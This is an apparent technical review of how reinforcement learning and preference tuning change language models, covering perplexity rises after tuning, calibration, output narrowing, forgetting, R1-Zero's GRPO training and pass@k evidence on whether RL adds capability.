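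A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a more common response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and the remaining third is spread thinly over many worthless responses. The average reward is 0.617. REINFORCE changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times its margin over that average, so the common response's logit gains 0.142 and the best one's gains only 0.064. That is less than the probability-weighted average gain of 0.081, so the best response becomes less likely even though its logit rises.

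A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because any penalty weak enough to let the model improve also lets the probability of the best response fall to nearly zero. Resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest version of the model at regular intervals provably prevents the collapse for models that are linear in fixed features. The collapse is a worst case and may be rare in real training runs. But it means that even a perfect measurement of the base model's coverage wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome, because the RL algorithm matters as well.

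Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show that when RL succeeds, the number of times it must consult the checker grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability the base model assigns to the correct response. If the goal is an error rate below ε across all problems, α is the ε-quantile of this probability, meaning that the base model assigns the correct response a probability of α or less on the hardest fraction ε of problems.

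The target error rate therefore determines which of the two equal-loss models needs less training. Model B already meets a target of 20%. For a target of 5%, the relevant probability is e⁻⁵ for model A and e⁻⁵⁰ for model B, so only model A can realistically reach it.

When the base model does no better than random guessing on a problem, the amount of training RL needs grows exponentially with the length of the response. If the reward instead confirms after each token that the response is correct so far, the amount grows only in proportion to length, and RL can solve problems that were out of the base model's reach. The proofs cover linear models with fixed features and one correct response per prompt, so they indicate how training requirements scale but don't predict them for any real model.

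Better exploration doesn't fully remove the need for coverage either. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that an algorithm can learn from few reward labels even when the base model's coverage is poor, but that it must still draw many samples from the model. This lower bound is again for the worst case, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that real language models also failed to learn a target behaviour from sparse rewards when its initial probability was almost zero.

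### When worked solutions are rare

The theory so far explains how a model with a decent loss can be a poor starting point for RL. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which a model looks useless after pretraining but becomes perfect after a little RL.

The task is parity, where the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Training sequences come in two forms. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the short form gives only the answer, −1. The long form gives the running product, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, whose last term is the answer. A fraction p_cot of the sequences are long ("cot" stands for chain of thought).

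The long form is easy to learn because each step multiplies the previous result by one more number. Researchers believe that learning to give the answer in one step takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. So a pretrained model soon learns to write a correct long solution with probability p_cot, the fraction of training examples with long solutions, and otherwise gives a short answer that is right half the time. Its accuracy when sampled is (1 + p_cot)/2, or 62.5% if p_cot is 0.25.

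Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, it does even worse. The threshold comes from the second token:

1. The first token of a long solution is the first input number, x₁. A short answer matches x₁ half the time by luck. The probability that the first token is x₁ is therefore p_cot + (1 − p_cot)/2 = (1 + p_cot)/2, which is more than half, so greedy decoding starts with x₁.
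2. Given that start, the probability that the solution continues is 2p_cot/(1 + p_cot), and the probability that it stops is (1 − p_cot)/(1 + p_cot).
3. Stopping is more likely whenever 1 − p_cot > 2p_cot, that is, whenever p_cot < 1/3.

Below one-third, the greedy model outputs x₁ and stops, which is right half the time. Above one-third, it writes out the full solution and is always right. Transformers trained on this task switched at about the same point.

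RL then raises the share of long solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse STaR, an algorithm that samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This filter keeps all the long solutions but only half of the short ones, so the long share p becomes 2p/(1 + p) and the odds of a long solution double in every round. Starting from p_cot = 0.25, one round raises the share to 0.4, which is past the threshold. Ignoring training error, a starting share of 1% takes six rounds to pass it and one in a million takes 19. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of (1 − p_cot)/p_cot.

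With 50 input numbers and p_cot = 0.25, transformers still had about 50% greedy accuracy after roughly ten million pretraining sequences. RL raised their accuracy to 100% almost immediately, and their responses grew from one token to 50.

Pretraining loss would barely reflect this. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 is long. Learning to write the running products lowers the loss on each long sequence by 50 ln 2, or about 35 nats, but lowers the average loss by only 0.035 nats per sequence. RL has something to amplify only if the model has made this small improvement. A greedy accuracy test would not detect it, because the model scores 50% both before and after.

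Pretraining still matters. RL sometimes failed when Tsilivis and colleagues started it from a checkpoint that was too early. When 5% of the sequences were long, RL was unreliable after 20,000 pretraining steps and succeeded more often after 50,000. With 11 or 12 input numbers, pretraining alone sometimes solved the task if it ran long enough. The proof covers a series of linear models rather than transformers, and its reward checks the whole chain of reasoning. It also assumes that the worked solutions in the data are correct, which is not true of much of the internet.

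The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 models trained to multiply two five-digit numbers, with full working in a quarter of the examples. Greedy accuracy was close to zero in pretraining and rose quickly under RL, provided the model had begun to learn from the worked examples. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the models never learned to write out the working in pretraining, and RL failed too.

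Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reasoning included in only 5% of the examples. RL soon raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with full reasoning in every example. The model then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that the model was by then drawing on its original pretraining, which their theory of two kinds of sequence doesn't cover.

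## Measured perplexity of preference-tuned models and their base models

Claim A is that a tuned model's perplexity on human text no longer tracks its usefulness. Testing it requires measuring how far tuning raises perplexity and whether people find the tuned model more useful anyway.

### Perplexity before and after tuning

Li and colleagues compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), with preference-tuned versions of each. They measured perplexity on nine bodies of text:

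- Wikipedia, web pages and arXiv papers, which resemble pretraining data
- BBC news stories and arXiv papers that appeared after the models' release
- Humpback, a set of instructions with responses
- three sets of conversations with assistants, two of them from Anthropic's own preference data.

The tuned models did consistently worse than their base models, even on the conversations. The newly published text matters because no model could have memorised it in pretraining.

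Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose after chat tuning, and Tjuatja and Neubig found that OLMo 2 7B's also rose after DPO, from 9.80 to 12.76 per word. The 13-billion-parameter base models scored 8.77 (Llama 2) and 8.76 (OLMo 2). The increase for OLMo 2 7B was almost three times the difference in perplexity between the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 base models.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well Alibaba's Qwen3 models perform when their weights are stored at lower precision. As a baseline, they also measured the perplexity of the full-precision models, both base and post-trained, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The figure below for the tuned 8-billion-parameter model comes from *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025), whose test settings may differ slightly.

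| Model | Text and unit | Base | Tuned | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Mixed text, per word | 9.86 | 13.91 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Mixed text, per word | 9.80 | 12.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | WikiText-2, per token | 12.7 | 20.9 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | WikiText-2, per token | 9.39 | 16.7 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | WikiText-2, per token | 7.90 | 13.7 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | WikiText-2, per token | 6.99 | 9.73 | 0.33 |

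Perplexity can rank a tuned model below a much less capable base model. The tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a higher perplexity on Wikipedia than the 0.6-billion-parameter base model (13.7 against 12.7), but it scores 69.7% on MMLU, while the smaller model scores 52.3%.

Among the tuned models alone, MMLU accuracy still rises as perplexity falls, from 47.1% at a perplexity of 20.9 to 60.0% at 16.7 and 69.7% at 13.7. So in this family, claim A holds for comparisons between base and tuned models, but not for comparisons among tuned ones. Ranking these tuned models is a fairly easy test, since size alone would produce the same order. It doesn't show whether perplexity would correctly rank tuned models from different developers, who use different recipes.

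If tuning raises loss because acting and predicting compete for a limited number of weights, the rise should shrink as models grow. The Qwen3 results support this only weakly. On WikiText-2, the rise shows no trend across the three smallest models. On web pages, it is 0.40 nats at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.36 at both 1.7 and 4 billion. The 8-billion model has the smallest rise on both texts, but that comparison combines results from two studies. Qwen3's post-training also included training on reasoning, so preference tuning may not have caused all of the rise.

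Averages also hide some exceptions. Tjuatja and Neubig built a tool that sorts words in context into fine-grained groups and looks for groups where one of two models gives the actual words much more probability than the other does. The chat models predicted some features of dialogue and conversation better than their base models did. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' result on chat data, since a model can predict certain features of a conversation better and still predict the whole conversation worse.

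### Tokenisers, chat templates and contamination

A tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokeniser, so perplexity per token is a fair comparison within a pair. It isn't a fair comparison across model families, so Tjuatja and Neubig split the text at spaces and multiplied the probabilities of the tokens inside each word. The table's per-word and per-token rows can be compared only in direction.

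Chat templates are harder to deal with, because a perplexity test on web pages leaves out the turn markers that a tuned model usually sees. This can make a large difference. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports the entropy of a model's predictions, which is the loss the model would expect if the text came from its own distribution. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 1.74 nats per token on web text without a template and 0.02 on its own chat responses.

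That comparison changes both the text and the format, so they also varied the two separately. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts, presented as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn, or with no template. Its entropy was lower on its own answers, and lower still when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn. The base model's entropy was almost the same on its tuned version's answers as on other models' answers, and format affected it only modestly.

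Perplexity on raw web text therefore measures a tuned model outside the setting where tuning changed it most. Li and colleagues' result on chat data is probably the most sensitive to this. Putting human-written replies inside the assistant's turn could widen or narrow the gap, because the turn markers indicate what kind of text is coming but also make the model more confident about the exact words.

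The third problem is contamination. Tjuatja and Neubig took their text from Dolma, an open collection of training data, and OLMo 2's training data derives partly from it. If the base model had memorised some of the test documents and tuning made it forget them, perplexity would rise without any loss of general skill.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They re-ran the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the chosen documents added, and compared the result with the official run. Training once on a new document lowered the loss on it by 0.022 nats per token relative to its held-out partner. After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, 89% of that difference remained.

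Even if tuning had erased the whole advantage, that would explain less than a tenth of OLMo 2 7B's 0.26-nat rise, after adjusting for words being slightly longer than tokens. The effect is larger for heavily repeated text. 32 exposures lowered the loss by 0.73 nats, so a classic novel that appears in dozens of places on the web could contribute a good deal. But Li and colleagues found a change in the same direction on text too new for anyone to have trained on, so contamination can't be the main explanation.

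Contamination can also make a tuned model look better at prediction. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards lowered a Qwen model's perplexity on the answers to contaminated benchmarks, while its perplexity on a clean benchmark stayed high.

### How much of the rise comes from preference tuning

All the tuned models above also went through SFT, which may account for some of the rise in loss. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on each of three kinds of text and reported perplexity separately after SFT and after PPO.

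PPO changed perplexity little. The largest rises were for Pythia-410M, from 6.5 to 7.3 on children's stories and from 25.4 to 27.5 on Wikipedia articles. For SmolLM2-360M, perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 16.7 to 16.9. Taken at face value, this suggests that SFT causes most of the increase in perplexity in ordinary tuning.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Training lasted only 250 steps. The reward model was trained on artificial comparisons in which the original text always beat a version that was cut short, shuffled or swapped for text from another example. This reward favours resemblance to human text, and in that case theory predicts little or no rise in loss. Human raters reward other things. The paper also says in one place that perplexity was measured on generated text and in another that it was measured on reference text. Only perplexity on reference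 text would bear on claim A.

How much of the perplexity difference between large preference-tuned models and their base models comes from preference tuning remains uncertain. The InstructGPT experiments suggest that some of it does, since adding pretraining text to the reinforcement learning stage reversed most of the drop in test scores.

### Usefulness over the same period

The best-known evidence that a more useful model can be worse at predicting text comes from a 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues. They asked people to compare responses to prompts of the kind OpenAI's customers sent. The raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even before tuning, a model that small predicts web text far less well than the large GPT-3, so perplexity would have ranked the two in the opposite order.

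Raters' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 could reflect better instruction-following rather than greater capability, since GPT-3 hadn't learned to treat a prompt as a request and might continue a question with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by giving the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good responses. Raters still preferred the InstructGPT model of the same size 71% of the time, compared with 85% without the examples. Much of the advantage therefore remains when GPT-3 is prompted better, but people's preferences don't measure what a model is capable of.

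Benchmarks come closer to measuring capability, and the effect of tuning on benchmark scores depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tuned models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on standard language tests, sometimes severely. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

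If perplexity on human text rises at every size while benchmark scores fall for small models and rise for large ones, a developer can't infer from the change in perplexity whether a model's scores fell or rose. Large models don't always gain, though. In Zheng and colleagues' figures, post-training lowered Qwen3's MMLU score at all four sizes in the table, by between 1 and about 5 percentage points, although few people would choose the base models as assistants for that reason.

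### Where the probability goes

A model's probabilities sum to one, so the probability that tuning takes away from human text must go elsewhere, and most of it goes to the model's own preferred responses. When Li and colleagues ran the tuned Llama 2 models on their own output, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both their own output and human text.

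This confidence shows up as repetition across answers. The team sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. At the same sampling settings, 81% of the four-token sequences from the 70-billion-parameter base model were unique, compared with 44% from the tuned model. When they made the base model's sampling more conservative, so that both models had about the same variety of short sequences, the tuned model still reused long ones much more. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the tuned model's responses, and a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence.

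Li and colleagues aligned the 100 responses using software that biologists use to align DNA sequences. The tuned model's answers contained the same phrases in the same order, with varied wording in between, and were most alike at the beginning and the end. The base model's answers shared no such sequence of phrases. The researchers interpret the shared phrases as an outline and a sign of planning ahead. That is plausible, but a reward that favoured certain stock phrases would produce the same pattern.

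Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar narrowing of subject matter. They gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. In all eight subject areas, the tuned model concentrated on fewer topics than its base model.

More recent models seem to repeat themselves more, which makes each model's responses easier for that model to predict. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared many responses to the same prompts from five model families, using one model per family per year from 2024 to 2026 and 25 measures of content and style. A model's own responses changed significantly on 22 measures, and became more alike on 17 of those. Responses from different models mostly became less alike.

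Tuning also affects calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained models on part of MMLU. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

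Poor calibration raises loss even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.8, its average loss is 0.50 nats. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.95 and is still right 80% of the time, its average loss is 0.64 nats, and the extra 0.14 nats is due entirely to overconfidence.

### Whether SFT or preference tuning narrows the output

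People often blame RLHF for this narrowing. Models with published checkpoints from each stage make it possible to check, and the results don't agree.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens to which a model assigns substantial probability. On a story-writing task with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. With the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another comparison, which included other training algorithms, SFT made the largest cut, from 4.05 to 2.35.

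*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model's probabilities sharpen at every stage. Confident wrong answers also become more common. SFT lowered the entropy of the answer's first token from 3.625 to 2.818.

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how much lower the entropy of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 is on its own text than on other models' text. The base model showed essentially no difference. A gap appeared after SFT, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the gap to user turns and plain text, and reinforcement learning widened it.

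Qiu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about style. In the two training pipelines they studied, a model's characteristic habits of wording and layout appeared during SFT, and preference tuning then strengthened some and weakened others. They also cite Karouzos and colleagues (2026), who found that the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training data and the pipeline.

The narrowing starts with SFT in all of these cases, and SFT is sometimes the larger cause, so it seems safe to say that RLHF isn't solely responsible. Differences between the two OLMo 2 models suggest that which stage narrows output more can depend on model size or details of the recipe, so there may be no general ranking of the stages. These studies also measure the models' own responses, and a stage that narrows those a lot doesn't necessarily raise loss on web pages by a similar amount.

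### Whether the skill is lost or masked

A tuned model could predict human text worse because it has lost knowledge, or because it still has the knowledge but its output probabilities are distorted. The difference matters to anyone who has only the tuned model and wants to know what it could do after a little more training or different prompting.

The simplest kind of distortion is overconfidence, which can be corrected by raising the temperature. A model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing all the logits by a temperature greater than 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the example with two answers, a temperature of about 2.1 turns 0.95 back into 0.8 and removes the whole 0.14-nat penalty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a temperature of 2.5 largely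 repaired an RLHF model's calibration on exam-style questions.

But temperature can't be the full explanation for ordinary text, because dividing by T never changes the order of the tokens, and Li and colleagues found that tuning had changed it. In their test, the model reads a story passage from the LAMBADA dataset and has to name the last word. The score is the number of wrong words it ranks above the right one.

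| Llama 2 model | Right first time | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7B tuned | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70B tuned | 66.5% | 8.64 |

The two sizes seem to get worse in different ways. The smaller tuned model gets the word wrong on its first guess much more often than its base model does. The larger one is right on its first guess almost as often as its base model, but its average number of wrong guesses rises by 40%. If every success in the middle column means zero wrong guesses, then on the passages it misses, the larger model ranks about 26 wrong words above the right one, up from 19. For the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that number stays at 23 or 24. So the larger model mainly got worse at ranking plausible words below its first guess, which is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards only the response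 the model gives.

The test covers one dataset and one family of models, and it doesn't rule out every kind of masking. For example, tuning might make certain tokens more likely in every context, which would lower the right word's rank without removing any knowledge. A fixed correction to each token's logit would undo this.

*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) explains how to test such a correction fairly. An adjustment fitted to a particular text improves almost any model's predictions of that text, including the base model's, so a fair test fits it to both models and counts only the extra benefit to the tuned one. Suppose the correction lowers the base model's loss from 2.0 to 1.95 nats and the tuned model's from 2.3 to 2.1. The tuned model improves by 0.2 nats and the base model by 0.05, so the extra benefit is 0.15 nats. That is half of the original 0.3-nat gap, compared with two-thirds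 if the base model's improvement is ignored.

Li and colleagues also trained the base and tuned models further on text from each of the nine sources and measured perplexity again. The tuned models still had higher perplexity, even on chat data. The researchers conclude only that the damage isn't trivial to reverse.

This result is weaker evidence that the skill is gone. The base models received the same extra training and also improved, so a tuned model could regain everything it had lost and still do worse than its base model. A better test would measure how much training a tuned model needs to get back to its base model's original loss. If a few million tokens were enough, the tuned model must have kept the knowledge, because no model learns to predict English from so little text.

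In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the advantage on documents that the model had seen once fell to 70% of its original size after SFT, then rose to 90% after DPO. DPO didn't train on those documents, so it probably couldn't have restored the memory of them if SFT had erased it. But DPO also widened the differences between documents overall. Relative to that spread, the advantage kept shrinking, from 0.71 standard deviations before tuning to 0.65 after SFT and 0.58 after DPO. Which documents had the largest advantage also changed considerably. Much of the memory therefore survived, but it became harder to detect from the probabilities.

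Evidence from inside the models suggests the same, though it comes from different tasks. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and tuning made those answers worse on average. On a second task, judging whether statements with and without a "not" were true, several base models answered badly even though their internal states contained the correct answer, and tuning fixed their answers. In both cases, tuning mostly changed how a model used information it already had. This is only an analogy, because predicting the next token isn't the same as answering a question about a text.

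The sharp dependence on context is perhaps the best reason to think that part of the skill is masked. Li and colleagues counted how many tokens a tuned model gives a probability above one in 100 million. The number is far lower than a base model's on the tuned model's own output, but slightly higher on human text. A model that had simply become overconfident would have a lower number on both. The tuned model evidently still spreads probability over many tokens on human text, though somewhat less accurately than before.

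Rescaling a chat model's outputs would probably undo some of the rise in loss, but some would probably remain without further training. Overconfidence explains much of the damage to calibration on exam questions, but it doesn't explain why the correct word in a story fell in the model's ranking. A rescaled chat model may therefore not predict text as well as its base model.

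## Experiments that apply reasoning reinforcement learning to one base model

RL leaves a base model's pretraining loss unchanged, so this loss can't be used to measure any capability gained from RL. Experiments on a single base model can't settle the interesting version of claim B, which compares two base models after the same RL recipe. But they show how large these gains can be and what RL changes in a model.

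### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained this model directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT in between, so the whole change in its scores comes from RL. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is a variant of PPO that judges each answer against other answers to the same question. Training repeats these steps:

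1. The model writes 16 answers to a question. The prompt asks for the reasoning first and then the final answer.
2. A program checks each answer. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on test cases. There is a further reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer inside the right markers.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.
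4. An update pushes up the probability of answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest. GRPO limits the size of each change and adds a small KL penalty.
5. The updated model answers new questions.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

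DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, so the model generated about 5.3 million answers. Every 400 updates, DeepSeek reset the KL penalty's reference point to the latest version of the model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that, at least in simple models, resetting the reference point this way stops the best response from disappearing.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several responses raised the score to 86.7%. The model also wrote much longer responses and more often checked its work or tried another approach. Both the score and the response length jumped after 8,200 updates, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, so some of the gain depended on allowing longer responses.

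Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the RL used only about a fifth as much compute as DeepSeek's pretraining.

Part of a gain like this can come from better formatting, because base models often reach the right result but put it where the checker doesn't look. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a correct result in any box in the response, which raised the score of their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on every benchmark. Under this rule, GRPO still raised pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 64.5% to 77.5%, so formatting explains some of the usual improvement but not all of it.

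### Loss on human text after reasoning RL

Preference-tuned models predict human text worse than their base models do. It is much less clear whether reasoning RL has the same effect, because there are few direct measurements. The Qwen3 perplexities in the previous section reflect other kinds of post-training as well as reasoning RL, and most studies of what RL damages measure benchmark scores instead of loss.

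In theory, a large gain in score could come with only a tiny rise in loss. Suppose R1-Zero's base model had solved every AIME problem 15.6% of the time, and RL had raised this to 77.9% without changing the relative odds among correct answers or among wrong ones. The loss on the base model's own answers would then rise by 0.88 nats per answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that increases perplexity by less than 0.1%. Real training changes much more than this, including the length and style of the answers.

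Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, provide the best indirect evidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. Both methods used the same prompts, and the RL had no KL penalty. The team trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU. Scores hardly changed after RL but fell substantially after SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

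The best predictor of this forgetting was KL(π₀‖π) on the new task, which is the rise in loss on the starting model's own answers. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with a small image classifier. So a rise in loss did indicate damage to other skills here, although the loss was measured on text written by a model, not by people.

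RL caused less forgetting because the model was trained on its own answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, it forgot about as little as with GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from other sources behaved like SFT. In the toy experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the training labels were as close as possible to the model's original outputs. This suggests that most of the forgetting comes from SFT on text to which the model assigns low probability.

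In two other studies, RL also did little harm. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), SFT on answers written by a larger Llama model reduced accuracy on other tasks more than GRPO did. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further RL had a negligible effect on instruction following in models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

But average scores can hide forgetting. A model that forgets 10% of the facts in a test and learns another 10% has the same score as before. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, with a correction for lucky guesses. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models. Forgetting was generally low when reasoning training started from a base model,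 but moderate (10% to 20%) for general knowledge and higher for questions about culture.

Harmon and colleagues' study doesn't separate RL from SFT, because the two showed similar patterns. Its models also came from different developers and were trained on different data, so Shenfeld and colleagues' controlled experiment is better evidence about which method causes more forgetting. But the study shows that RL isn't always harmless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, forgot answers in many categories, mainly because it had become bad at following the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

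*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* comes closest to a direct measurement. It reports how the open model OLMo 3 changed under random rewards, which were unrelated to the quality of its answers. With 10,000 varied prompts, log-likelihood fell by similar amounts in mathematics, code and instruction following, so loss rose in all three. With 100 mathematics prompts, the damage was mostly confined to mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while MMLU fell only from about 65% to 62%. RL can therefore damage prediction well beyond its training task, but results from random rewards are weak evidence about the effect of accurate ones.

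Reasoning RL probably raises loss on human text less than SFT on another model's answers does. This is an inference from benchmarks and KL divergence. Anyone with a base model and its RL-trained version could easily check it by measuring the loss of both models on newly published articles.

### Whether RL adds capability or makes existing answers more frequent

R1-Zero's gain could mean that RL taught the model to solve problems its base model could not, or that RL made it much more likely to give correct answers that the base model already gave occasionally.

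Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap.

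With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23. Luck is even less likely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

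Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found much the same pattern. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column gives the results for SELF, a modified recipe they designed to prevent the decline.

| Benchmark | pass@1, base | pass@1, GRPO | k | pass@k, base | pass@k, GRPO | pass@k, SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 81.8% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
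| AIME 2025 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 1,024 | 67.6% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| MATH-500 | 59.7% | 80.4% | 256 | 96.0% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Minerva | 11.6% | 29.4% | 256 | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |

Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO raised pass@1 every time and lowered pass@k in 10 of 12 cases.

**Perplexity of the RL-trained model's answers.** To test whether the base model would have written the RL-trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues also measured its perplexity on them for two AIME problems. It was similar to the base model's perplexity on the more typical of its own solutions. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how probable each model found the other's answers to part of MATH-500 as training progressed. The RL-trained model's answers became steadily more probable under the base model, while the base model's answers, including the correct ones, became less probable under the RL-trained model.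 RL was concentrating probability on answers that the base model already favoured.

Low perplexity is weak evidence that RL added nothing, though, because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one insight, and the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the token that introduces it. That token adds 13.8 nats to the total log loss but raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4%. The perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never generate the solution. The pass@k results are more convincing because a model has to produce the whole solution itself.

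The random-reward results are further evidence that RL mainly amplifies what a model already does. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the 100 mathematics prompts, although they contained no information about which answers were right. Training probably reinforced whatever the model sampled most often, which for this model on these problems was usually correct. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RL changes a model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

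Pass@k can fall because a model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning to solve one can make correct solutions to another less likely. Nguyen and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes reason by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so RL made the models use it almost always. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, so the models stopped finding some solutions there that they had found before RL.

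*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 of its sampled answers are wrong. Training may then settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one. Problems the base model never solves can't contribute to the decline.

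**Evidence that RL can add capability.** Liu and colleagues make the main opposing argument in their ProRL study. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Nguyen and colleagues report that Liu's team blames the usual decline partly on RL runs that are too short.

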